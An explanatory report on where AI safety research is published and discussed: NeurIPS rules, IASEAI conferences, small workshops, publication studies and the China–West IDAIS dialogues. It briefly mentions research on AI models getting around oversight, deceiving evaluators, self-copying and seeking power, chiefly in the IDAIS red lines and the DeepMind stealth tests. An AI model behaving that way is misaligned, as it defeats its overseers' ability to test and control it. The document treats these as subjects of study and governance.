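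In 2025 NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers, about one for each submission. If every paper gets four reviews, each reviewer writes about four. Another 1,985 people served as area chairs, who each oversee around 11 papers and summarise the reviews in a "meta-review". To get reviews done, the organisers now penalise reviewers who have also submitted a paper if they neglect their reviewing. These reviewers cannot see the reviews of their own paper until they finish the ones they owe, and those who are grossly negligent may have their own paper rejected.

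Authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters but cannot revise the paper. They then discuss it with the reviewers and the area chair. The reviewers and area chair hold a final discussion without the authors, so an area chair may raise a new objection that the authors never get to answer. Some authors complained about this in 2025, and the chairs replied that a fair remedy would add weeks to a timetable that the conference date had already fixed.

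NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. Authors must disclose their funding and competing interests over the previous 36 months, so readers of a NeurIPS paper on AI risk can see whether an AI company paid for the work. Authors also write a summary of up to 150 words for people outside the field, including journalists and policymakers.

### Who gets a place

Nobody needs an invitation to attend NeurIPS. Under the rules NeurIPS (2026) explained in August, each accepted paper in the core tracks comes with one guaranteed place, for the author who will present it. Each accepted workshop paper also reserves a place. The organising team and the best reviewers attend free. Everyone else, including a paper's other authors, registers on a first-come, first-served basis or joins a waiting list, whose order is partly random. Later in the autumn, NeurIPS (2026) reopened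 registration to the public for Sydney and Atlanta because places were left over after authors and the waiting list had had their turn.

The practical barriers are money and travel. At least one author of every accepted paper must buy more than an online pass, and NeurIPS may withdraw a paper's status as a publication if nobody presents it in person. An author with a serious reason for not travelling may send a substitute. NeurIPS has a student rate, and authors can nominate one student author per paper for financial aid in exchange for volunteering. NeurIPS (2026) also offers limited free childcare.

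Spreading the conference over several countries is meant to help people who cannot easily reach one of them. NeurIPS (2025) announced the Mexico City site as a pilot to improve accessibility and planned for around 500 people. The site received less than 2% of the in-person registrations. The 2026 conference is divided much more substantially, with over half the workshops outside Sydney.

NeurIPS has sites in three countries, so a researcher who has trouble getting a visa for one may be able to attend in another, but authors do not fully control where they go. The organisers collected authors' preferences until 30 September. If a site fills up, they use a lottery that takes need and preference into account, and they allow no changes afterwards. An author who needed a visa therefore had at most about ten weeks between learning which country they would go to and arriving there.

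A dispute over sanctions caused more alarm. The 2026 handbook had linked to a US government sanctions tool that covers many more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. In an apology on the conference home page, *2026 Conference* (2026), NeurIPS blamed miscommunication between the foundation that runs the conference and its legal team. It replaced the link and said its policy was consistent with those of ACM and IEEE, two large professional bodies in computing and engineering. This is NeurIPS's own account, and it does not name the institutions that the broader restrictions would have excluded.

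Even after the correction, NeurIPS welcomes submissions only from "compliant institutions and individuals". A conference that anyone can apply to is one of the easier ways for scientists from rival countries to meet, and a mistake in a handbook put that access in doubt.

### Safety as a subject and safety as a rule

The organisers list 21 subject areas in the 2026 call for papers, and none of them names safety or alignment, although health, sustainability, the social sciences and creative work each have an area. A paper on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests would have to go under something like "Language and multimodal language models" or "Socio-technical aspects of AI". Researchers can still submit safety papers, because the organisers also invite work that fits none of the areas, but readers can't count those papers by adding up the conference's own categories.

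The NeurIPS Code of Ethics uses the word "safety" differently. Under the code, authors should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill", directly, through side effects or by misuse. The code covers seven other areas of concern, including surveillance, discrimination and the environment. It also bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

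If a reviewer or area chair suspects an ethics violation, ethics reviewers comment on the paper and the authors can respond. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025. They cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, even if the science is good.

Ethics review therefore deals with harm that a submitted paper might cause and is separate from AI safety research, but a paper can involve both. For example, a new method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards is useful both to people who want to repair them and to anyone who wants to misuse the chatbot. Under the code, authors in this position should follow the system owner's procedure for reporting the flaw.

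Loss of human control over AI is not one of the eight areas. NeurIPS asks authors to think about the negative effects of their work on society, but it doesn't require a section about them. A paper on training more capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can pass review without mentioning catastrophic risk. The alignment journal proposed in 2021 would have been stricter.

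### Position papers

The position-paper track is the part of NeurIPS that best suits an argument about catastrophic risk. A position paper argues for something people should do, whereas papers in the other tracks generally report completed work. NeurIPS (2026) accepts methods from any discipline, so a philosopher or a lawyer can submit a position paper. The title has to state the position. Claims about machine-learning systems need support from technical research, and the organisers warn that the urgency of a cause "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument". Accepted papers go into the official proceedings.

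When the track was new, NeurIPS (2025) described its core goal as "stimulating conversation and debate". The 2026 organisers say it "aims at pluralism" and encourage authors to include a section on opposing views. The same year's proceedings could therefore contain a paper calling for a halt to frontier AI training and another arguing against one.

In 2026 the track received 969 submissions, many of which seemed to break a new rule that people must substantially write the papers themselves. The track's chairs checked for this with Pangram, a program that divides a text into short stretches and estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote each one (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 papers without review and asked for evidence that another 123 followed the rule.

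For comparison, the chairs ran the program on a sample of submissions to the datasets and evaluations track. At its default settings, the program flagged at least 90% of the stretches of text in 42.7% of the position papers, but in only 9.3% of the sampled submissions. The chairs think something specific to the position-paper track is partly responsible. The most obvious explanation is that a position paper needs no new data, so a language model can write a complete one from a short instruction.

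The evidence for individual rejections is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. The chairs tested different uses of AI on only ten samples of text, although they set cautious thresholds and considered other evidence, such as an author's failure to declare AI use. People who write seriously about AI risk are in an awkward position, because the track most open to their arguments is also the one where reviewers have the most reason to wonder whether AI wrote the paper.

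### The 2026 workshops, sorted by title

Workshops also suit safety research, because their organisers can choose a theme that the main call for papers leaves out. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, or 22%. It invited 1,021 reviewers and recruited 353. At least two of them assessed each proposal for its likely impact, its organisers and speakers, and its fit with NeurIPS, among other things. The workshop chairs then tried to balance research areas, so a good proposal in a crowded area could lose to a weaker one in a less crowded area.

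How many of the 48 Sydney workshops count as safety work depends heavily on the definition. The table sorts them by title alone, placing each in the first group from the top whose test it meets. A workshop on interpretable models for science therefore counts as related work.

| Group | Test | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The title contains the word "safety" | 1 |
| Related work | The title concerns aligning, explaining, evaluating or verifying AI systems | 8 |
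| Robots and physical AI | The title mentions robots, or "physical" or "embodied" AI | 7 |
| Science, health and environment | The title mentions a science, medicine, climate or energy | 13 |
| Models, methods and computing | Everything else | 19 |

Only the third workshop on Agents in the Wild, which also covers security, has "safety" in its title. Of the eight workshops on related work, one is about alignment between people and AI systems. Four are about explaining what AI systems do, including one on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. The other three are about evaluating or verifying AI systems, though one of them covers benchmarks for business tasks and may be more about whether agents are useful than whether they are safe.

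A more generous rule would add seven titles that mention privacy, robustness, reliability, faithfulness, trust, failure modes or the verification of AI-assisted science. The total would then be 16 of the 48, or a third, compared with 2% under the strict rule. A figure for the share of safety work at a conference is therefore of little use unless the rule behind it is given.

Workshop titles also don't show how much time will go to safety. One Sydney workshop is about AI systems that do machine-learning research by themselves, which many people worried about catastrophic risk watch closely. Its organisers might spend the day on the dangers or never mention them. No Sydney title mentions catastrophe or the loss of human control, but speakers can raise either subject in a workshop on verifying agents.

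The list doesn't show whether reviewers favour or neglect safety, because that would require knowing the subjects of the 352 rejected proposals. Splitting the conference also separates people with common interests. For example, people at the safety workshop in Sydney will miss the Paris workshop on the security of language models, which is on the same weekend.

### How large a share is safety research?

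AAAI, the society whose 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control of AI, now has an official label for some alignment papers. Its January 2026 conference in Singapore included a special track on AI alignment. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists 106 papers in the track (*40th AAAI 2026*, 2026).

The papers in AAAI's alignment track take up 979 pages and end on page 38,182 of the proceedings. If the numbering starts at 1, that is 2.6% of the pages up to that point, and a little less of the whole because more papers follow. This figure uses a purely administrative definition, counting a paper if AAAI published it in that track.

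The figure leaves out any safety papers in AAAI's other tracks. Judging by the titles, it also includes work that few people would call safety research. One paper evaluates how well language models write Chinese essays, another is about diagnosing skin cancer, and a third proposes a way to score three-dimensional shapes. "Alignment" seems to have covered almost anything that matched an AI system to human preferences or made its behaviour easier to understand. Only 13 of the 106 titles contain "safe", "safer" or "safety".

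About ten titles clearly concern the problems that people in the 2021 journal debate had in mind. They include papers on measuring how well language models deceive, misalignment caused by treating means as ends, and supervising AI systems whose reasoning is hard for people to check. Two more are about governance. One argues that governments could probably detect developers who split up their computing to avoid regulation, and the other is about reporting harmful incidents.

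Ryan, who argued in 2021 for waiting, estimated that the leading conferences had about ten safety papers in the previous year. A single track at one conference now has about ten by a narrow definition and about a hundred by AAAI's. The comparison is rough because Ryan gave no exact definition, but this much growth is hard to explain by labelling alone. People who expected mainstream conferences to accept more safety work were largely right. However, the accepted work is mostly research on the behaviour of present-day models, with only a little of the theory that, according to the 2021 essay, risked having no venue.

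Workshops at ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, have a similar emphasis. ICML (2024) hosted a one-day workshop in Vienna on "the next generation of AI safety", with invited talks, short presentations and two poster sessions. Its organisers wanted to improve the safety of advanced systems "as they are deployed", through work on subjects such as content moderation and training methods. They also invited discussion of the conflict between safety and efficiency. Submissions closed on 30 May and authors received decisions on 18 June, a schedule that allowed very recent work to be included but left little time to check proofs.

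ICML 2026 had a workshop on aligning AI with the diversity of human values, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, a website that lists calls for papers. The workshop accepted unfinished research and policy papers of four to eight pages and did not formally publish them.

### Why NeurIPS takes no position on risk

NeurIPS does not issue a collective statement on the dangers of AI, and it has no process for drafting one or having attendees approve it. The stated purpose of the foundation behind the conference is "to foster the exchange of research advances", which does not require participants to agree. Registering does not commit anyone to an opinion.

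The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference could settle their principles by surveying guests they had chosen. NeurIPS has more than 26,000 registrants, many of them specialists in subjects such as robot learning or drug discovery, so the same survey there would be an opinion poll. Researchers have run such polls among people who publish at NeurIPS.

The board could issue a statement much more easily, but it would speak only for the board and might damage peer review. If NeurIPS declared AI a threat to humanity and reviewers then rejected a paper concluding that the threat was exaggerated, the author would have reason to suspect that the official view had influenced the decision. A declaration that the danger was small would create the same problem for authors who disagreed.

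The ban on papers that mainly aim to make weapons deadlier is the closest thing NeurIPS has to a red line on what researchers may do. The organisers can enforce it by rejecting a paper, but they have no such power over an AI company that trains a dangerous model and never submits anything.

The lack of a joint statement from NeurIPS is not evidence that its attendees are unconcerned about safety. Anyone who wants such a statement, or several days devoted to safety, has to organise a separate meeting, and some safety groups hold theirs in the same city and week as NeurIPS.

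## Conferences run by safety researchers

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a non-profit founded in 2024 and based in Paris. Its president, Stuart Russell, sat on the scientific committee for the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. He and IASEAI's interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, both work at the University of California, Berkeley. The association's yearly conference brings together engineers, lawyers, economists and campaigners, and anyone can submit a paper. Other organisers have kept to small technical meetings, often in the same city and week as NeurIPS or ICML.

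Sceptics of a separate safety venue predicted in 2021 that it would have little prestige and would isolate safety researchers from the people who build AI. These two kinds of meeting provide some evidence about whether those predictions were right.

### The OECD in Paris, February 2025

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025, a few days before the government summit in the same city. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, hosted it. The OECD's *artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists the organisation's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker, along with three Nobel laureates: the journalist Maria Ressa, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

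Attendance at the IASEAI conference was free but by invitation. People could request an invitation by sending a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The conference was therefore more open than Asilomar in 2017 but less open than NeurIPS. IASEAI also streamed it, so sceptics and journalists could watch even if they weren't invited.

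The conference had more than 40 talks. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists specialised tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and control of real systems. Yoshua Bengio spoke about the risks of autonomous agents, and Hinton about what it means for an AI system to understand something. Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

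The speakers disagreed about the main danger from AI. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington, summarises several of the talks. Stiglitz argued that the main problems with AI are social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's, and called trillion-dollar companies evidence of regulatory failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was most worried about AGI, which he said nobody knows how to control. He thought people could get the benefits they want, such as better healthcare, from narrower "tool AI".

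Kate Crawford, a guest at Asilomar in 2017, talked about the environment using the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it. For example, if a language model needs half the energy per answer but people ask it more than twice as many questions, total energy use rises. Ressa spoke about lies spreading online and told the AI researchers in the audience that they were partly responsible. Another session covered social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and how developers might use it to decide which values an AI system should follow.

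The speakers agreed much more about remedies. Stiglitz wanted new rules on tax, intellectual property and online information, Tegmark wanted regulators to treat AI companies as they treat drug companies, and Crawford wanted regulators to demand full accounts of energy use and emissions. A person could accept all three proposals while sharing only one speaker's main concern.

In *IASEAI '25* (2025), a participant from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, acknowledged that the event "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". The participant also favours regulation, but warned that the discussion had to include sceptics of it. According to Knott, one such sceptic, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval" at a different conference held nearby around the same summit.

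An open call for statements of interest won't correct this, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to apply to a conference with "safe" in its name, even if the organisers choose fairly among applicants.

### Who approved the call to action

The 2025 meeting ended with a ten-point call to action addressed to lawmakers, researchers and civil society. The demands included international cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. IASEAI issued the text in its own name, and the Center for AI Policy's account mentions no vote or survey of attendees, so the text is best read as the association's position.

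It is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the 2017 Asilomar principles, each of which needed the support of at least 90% of the guests. Binding standards are a much more specific demand than any of those principles, and an association can make such a demand more easily if it doesn't need 90% of a mixed audience to agree.

IASEAI held its conference just before the summit, which gave it a chance to influence governments, but there is little sign that it did. Knott reports that the leaders' final statement contained nothing concrete about AI risks, and asks how ideas from the side events could get into the agreements that leaders sign. It is also hard to get ideas from Track II talks into such agreements.

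### UNESCO House, February 2026

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026), which is about ten times the size of the Puerto Rico meeting and about 3% of the registrations at NeurIPS in 2025. The figure comes from a strongly admiring article, which calls the conference the year's most important meeting on AI governance. "Researchers" is a loose description, because staff of campaigning organisations gave some of the talks.

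The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one such session, on human values and social norms. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, discussed governance trends, and a colleague presented the centre's index of AI and democratic values. Zuzanna Wojciak of the human rights group WITNESS explained how AI-generated video makes real footage less useful as evidence. Two researchers from Zurich discussed political bias in language models. Tushita Jha, a researcher affiliated with a Stockholm centre, argued that the main goal of AI research should be to amplify human abilities rather than to build intelligent agents. At NeurIPS, that argument would belong in the position-paper track.

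Other presentations were technical. In DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence describes GRACE, a design for keeping AI agents within moral limits. It has three parts:

1. A "moral module" works out which actions are permitted in a situation. It uses logical rules, which it learns from the feedback of a moral instructor, usually a person.
2. A "decision module" surrounds the AI agent and picks the most effective action from those that are permitted.
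3. A "guardian" checks that the agent keeps to the limits.

The researchers illustrated the design with an AI therapy assistant. Because the rules are separate from the choice of action, people can inspect and correct them without retraining the agent. But the rules are only as good as the instructor's feedback, and the moral module still has to recognise which situation it is in.

The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the conference emphasised an urgent need for international red lines. Tegmark had also talked about red lines in 2025.

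The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance* states that the United States sent "no meaningful delegation" to the conference. This is thin evidence, since the piece is a short summary of another outlet's article, and a delegation usually means officials. American academics were involved. Nitzberg helped to organise the conference, Nathan Walker of the Rutgers lab presented an index of AI and human rights, and a professor from the University of Florida chaired the session. If the report is right, the American researchers who attended had few officials from their own government to persuade.

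### The first volume of proceedings

AAAI Press publishes the papers from the 2026 IASEAI conference. According to the press, authors assign their copyright, and papers can have at most ten pages of content, excluding references. It also says each paper gets a permanent identifier that lets libraries and search engines find it. Publishing the papers this way makes IASEAI an archival venue, so authors generally can't publish the same paper at NeurIPS afterwards.

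The IASEAI proceedings were published on 15 July 2026, almost five months after the meeting, and contain 58 items. The NeurIPS main track accepted about 90 times as many papers in 2025. Without the number of submissions, these counts don't show how selective IASEAI is compared with NeurIPS.

The papers run in alphabetical order of their first authors, and the 25 from Li to Scher are a reasonable sample. Judging by their titles, they divide roughly as follows:

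| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building or testing AI systems | 11 | How fine-tuning a model can accidentally weaken its safeguards |
| Law, policy, certification and company conduct | 9 | Whether AI companies' environmental policies match their actual impact |
| Users, society and research practice | 5 | Which tasks people want robots to do for them |

Some of the technical papers could have appeared at any machine-learning conference. One is about predicting foot complications in diabetic patients, and another simulates rare situations for testing self-driving cars. The word "safe" has about as broad a meaning here as "alignment" had in AAAI's special track. The policy papers are more distinctive. One proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and another reviews 775 data centres outside the United States to assess how far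 countries really control their own computing.

Prominent machine-learning researchers have had papers accepted at IASEAI. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet picture collection that helped start the deep-learning boom, is a co-author of the paper on household robots. A Google DeepMind team contributed tests of frontier models' capacity for stealth (getting around oversight) and situational awareness (understanding their own circumstances, such as whether they are being tested). Researchers with these careers can publish at NeurIPS whenever they have a suitable paper, so they evidently don't mind having their work appear at IASEAI.

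The prediction that a safety conference would receive only papers rejected by NeurIPS is harder to test, because most rejections are private. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) doesn't fit the prediction, because it addresses the IASEAI community directly and uses data downloaded in October 2025, after that year's NeurIPS decisions.

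### Small technical meetings

The second kind of conference has far fewer lawyers and diplomats than the first. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, runs Alignment Workshops, which usually last a day or two. It held one in New Orleans just before NeurIPS in December 2023 and another in Vienna beside ICML in July 2024. Attendance is by invitation, and a typical workshop has roughly 100 to 200 people. Most talks and discussions are about technical alignment, and some are about governance. The organisers post recordings of many of the talks, but they don't publish proceedings or ask participants to sign anything.

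The AI Safety Unconference is more informal. Its organisers held the first one in Montreal in 2018, during the week of NeurIPS. Participants propose the sessions and go to whichever ones interest them. This format suits half-formed ideas, and a newcomer can lead a discussion without passing any review. It also leaves very little for people who did not attend to read, cite or criticise.

The Technical AI Safety conference met in Tokyo in April 2024 and in Oxford in 2026. The Tokyo meeting was small and free to attend, with two days of lectures and a poster session. Its subjects included interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them). It did not formally publish papers. Unlike the other two, it was not attached to a large machine-learning conference, and researchers in Japan could attend without flying to North America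 or Europe.

Meeting alongside a large conference addresses much of the worry that safety researchers are isolated from machine learning, since the same person can attend an Alignment Workshop on Sunday and a NeurIPS poster session on Tuesday. But the contact is mostly one-way, because safety researchers can attend NeurIPS with an ordinary registration, while curious NeurIPS attendees can't join an invitation-only safety meeting on their own initiative.

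The same well-known people also speak at both kinds of event. Bengio spoke at the New Orleans workshop and Russell at the Vienna one, and both spoke at IASEAI. This is good evidence of overlap among senior figures, but little evidence about doctoral students, who have less money for travel, get fewer invitations, and would suffer most from joining a field that others ignored.

### Safety papers have stayed at the large conferences

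Safety papers have become more common at mainstream conferences, which suggests that separate meetings are not drawing safety researchers away. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven are large conferences on machine learning or language processing, including NeurIPS, and three specialise in ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

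The definition is fairly narrow. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, and leaves out general work on reliability.

IASEAI is currently far too small to have noticeably reduced the amount of safety research at NeurIPS and similar conferences, even if all 58 of its items would otherwise have gone there. Those items amount to less than a twentieth of Silva's total for 2025, and many of them would not meet Silva's definition. A conference of several thousand papers might have a different effect.

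Silva also reports that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at the seven mainstream conferences. Those conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the collection, so the figure is close to what chance would produce and isn't strong evidence of integration. The collection also contains no dedicated safety conference, so it can't show how many papers went to one.

The growth was uneven. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 37 papers in six years were about agent foundations, which supports the old complaint that theoretical work has trouble getting accepted at these conferences. Another 28 were mainly about dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, controlling untrusted AI systems, or biological risk. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field are almost absent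 from its peer-reviewed work.

That conclusion is too strong, since each paper could be counted under only one main subject. A paper on reading a model's internal states counts as interpretability even if its authors hope to detect deception. Still, only about one in every 2,500 papers accepted by the ten conferences took these dangers as its main subject. IASEAI published a paper of this kind, the DeepMind paper on stealth. Specialised venues may be most useful for such work and for the theory that the Tokyo meeting welcomed.

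### Sharing a conference does not guarantee contact

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics (here, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy) publish most of their papers at the same large conferences. The relationship between the two fields is a reason to doubt the assumption, made by opponents of separate venues, that researchers who publish in the same place will learn from each other.

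Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. They also found that chains of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random but kept the links, the figure was 21.5%.

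The two communities are separate, though less so than the 83.1% suggests. Slightly over half the authors in the network had used vocabulary from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities, and call these connections fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which happens in most sciences.

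Silva argues that the separation affects whose problems get attention. Among the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Several papers presented as ethics research showed that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, work badly for people who speak African American English. Silva acknowledges that this split follows partly from the definitions, because the classification normally puts social bias under ethics. The definitions don't explain as easily why so few safety papers mentioned race, since Silva checked for that separately.

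A separate conference might reduce the isolation between safety and ethics research. IASEAI has both subjects in its name, and its first proceedings include papers on fairness and bias as well as on guardrails and stealth. Roytburg and Miller praise it for uniting the two fields, but they note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks. They recommend joint tracks, review panels with members from both fields, and events that require technical and social scientists to write together. The DFKI researchers tried something similar at the 2026 conference, where they organised a workshop on human oversight of AI with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford.

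Neither of these two studies includes IASEAI's papers, but a fairly simple study could show whether IASEAI isolates its authors. Someone could count how many contributors to the 2026 proceedings had published at NeurIPS, ICML or similar conferences in the previous three years, then repeat the count three years later. Citations would show whether machine-learning researchers read what IASEAI publishes, but papers that came out in July 2026 have had little time to collect any. The small workshops are harder to study because they publish no papers, so outsiders can reliably trace only the speakers.

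## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which FAR.AI helped to start in 2023, bring together a few dozen senior scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and the West, for two to four days. The meetings are Track II (unofficial) diplomacy, and attendance is by invitation. Unlike FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, each meeting ends with a signed text.

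The four founders are Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists their aims as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments, and laying the groundwork for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

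The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, now organises the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first dialogue and then founded the forum, which began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced the forum's independence and the appointment of FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, to its board. The forum works with different partners for each dialogue.

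| Date | Venue | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | Beijing Academy of AI |
| September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Berggruen Institute |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| April 2026 | Royal Society, London | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

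The Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the partners, gives the venue of the first meeting as Ditchley Park in its announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), but Gardels places the meeting at Bletchley Park. The two are easy to confuse because the participants published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI summit at Bletchley.

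The scientists usually work on their statement before they present it to officials, so officials do not negotiate its wording. On the first day in Beijing, the scientists compared research agendas and possible regulations, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that in Venice, the scientists worked on their text before a group of policymakers and former heads of state arrived.

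### The organisers' case for small private talks

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) was published on the same day as the first statement and gives detailed advice on how to run such meetings. Fynn Heide, who now leads the Safe AI Forum, was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but had signed the Oxford statement and was its press contact. The report is a good guide to what an organiser hoped to achieve, but it is not an outside assessment.

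The authors drew on Pugwash, Asilomar, a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics, and handbooks of unofficial diplomacy. They acknowledged having "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular". They argued for privacy mainly because it encourages candour, as the organisers in Puerto Rico had. They also argued that a useful proposal is less likely to become controversial if outsiders don't know who first made it. They expected most of the benefit to come after the dialogues, when participants talked privately to their employers.

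They saw a different use for a public statement. A text signed by experts from both countries makes it harder for developers in either one to believe that nobody in the other worries about AI. American developers who believe this about China may think that caution only gives China an advantage, and Chinese developers may reason the same way about America. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes the related argument that talks between scientists can take some of the politics out of AI safety.

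Guest and colleagues acknowledged that privacy can reduce accountability. They thought its benefits outweighed this drawback for meetings of scientists, though perhaps not for meetings of governments. They also mentioned a counter-example: Paul Berg believed that admitting journalists to the 1975 Asilomar conference had kept its result from looking like the work of a secretive group.

The report also sets out three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

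- Hearing how powerful AI could become might make participants keener to build it. The authors had repeatedly seen people react this way.
- Scientists who meet counterparts from a rival country might look disloyal, or seem to be conducting foreign policy without permission, and lose influence at home.
- Researchers might give away technical ideas that speed up AI development. The authors thought this risk small, since anyone who wants to share such ideas can already publish them or present them at a conference.

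The organisers of the dialogues have followed only some of the advice. Guest and colleagues recommended neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, but the organisers have held two meetings in China and three in Western Europe, which gives each side a turn as host. Guest and colleagues also favoured a shared search for truth over negotiation, and suggested that a public summary could list the questions on which participants remain uncertain. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements have no such list. The need for signatures encourages leaving out whatever participants can't settle, as the 90% threshold did at Asilomar.

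### Five statements

The 2023 Oxford signatories asked governments to register AI models above a certain level of capability, to monitor large data centres, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also recommended "clear red lines", without specifying what these should be, and said operators should have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it.

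The Beijing signatories filled that gap. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence";
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
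4. be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The fifth line, on deception, helps keep tests for the other four reliable, because a system could otherwise pass them by hiding how it would behave outside the test. The lines also apply at different stages. The rule on power prohibits an action, but a developer could break the rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception just by building a model capable of these things, even without releasing it.

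The signatories proposed requiring developers to show through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their AI rules inadequate.

Some of the wording is too loose to enforce. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website that gives only its authors' views, points out that a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power could count as seeking power. The authors suggest forbidding actions that give a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That is a little clearer, but installing a useful program also makes an agent more capable, so regulators would have to argue about "substantially" instead of "unduly". The authors consider copying easier to define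 because it consists of identifiable actions.

The Venice meeting is known for calling AI safety a global public good, a phrase the Oxford signatories had already used. Such a good benefits every country, but each is tempted to leave others to pay for it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mainly added practical proposals. States would set up authorities to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and those authorities would write a joint plan for severe ones. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted minimum measures, including tripwires, which are signs of danger agreed in advance.

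Developers whose models passed an early-warning threshold would also have to present a safety case before releasing them. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They called for research into how states could check one another's claims, for instance through audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. They also asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from competition over AI capabilities.

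Futurism complained that the Venice text was vague about the actual risks. This is fair, since the signatories mention loss of control and malicious use without explaining how either would lead to catastrophe. They are much more precise about remedies, but two people could still sign with different things in mind. One might picture a safety case as a thorough report that any careful company could write, while the other might expect proof that a system respects a red line. The OECD post says that the developers of many current language models probably couldn't provide such proof, in which case a strict rule would keep those models off the market. The post accepts this consequence and compares it to requiring proof of safety from a nuclear operator who doesn't yet know how to build a safe plant.

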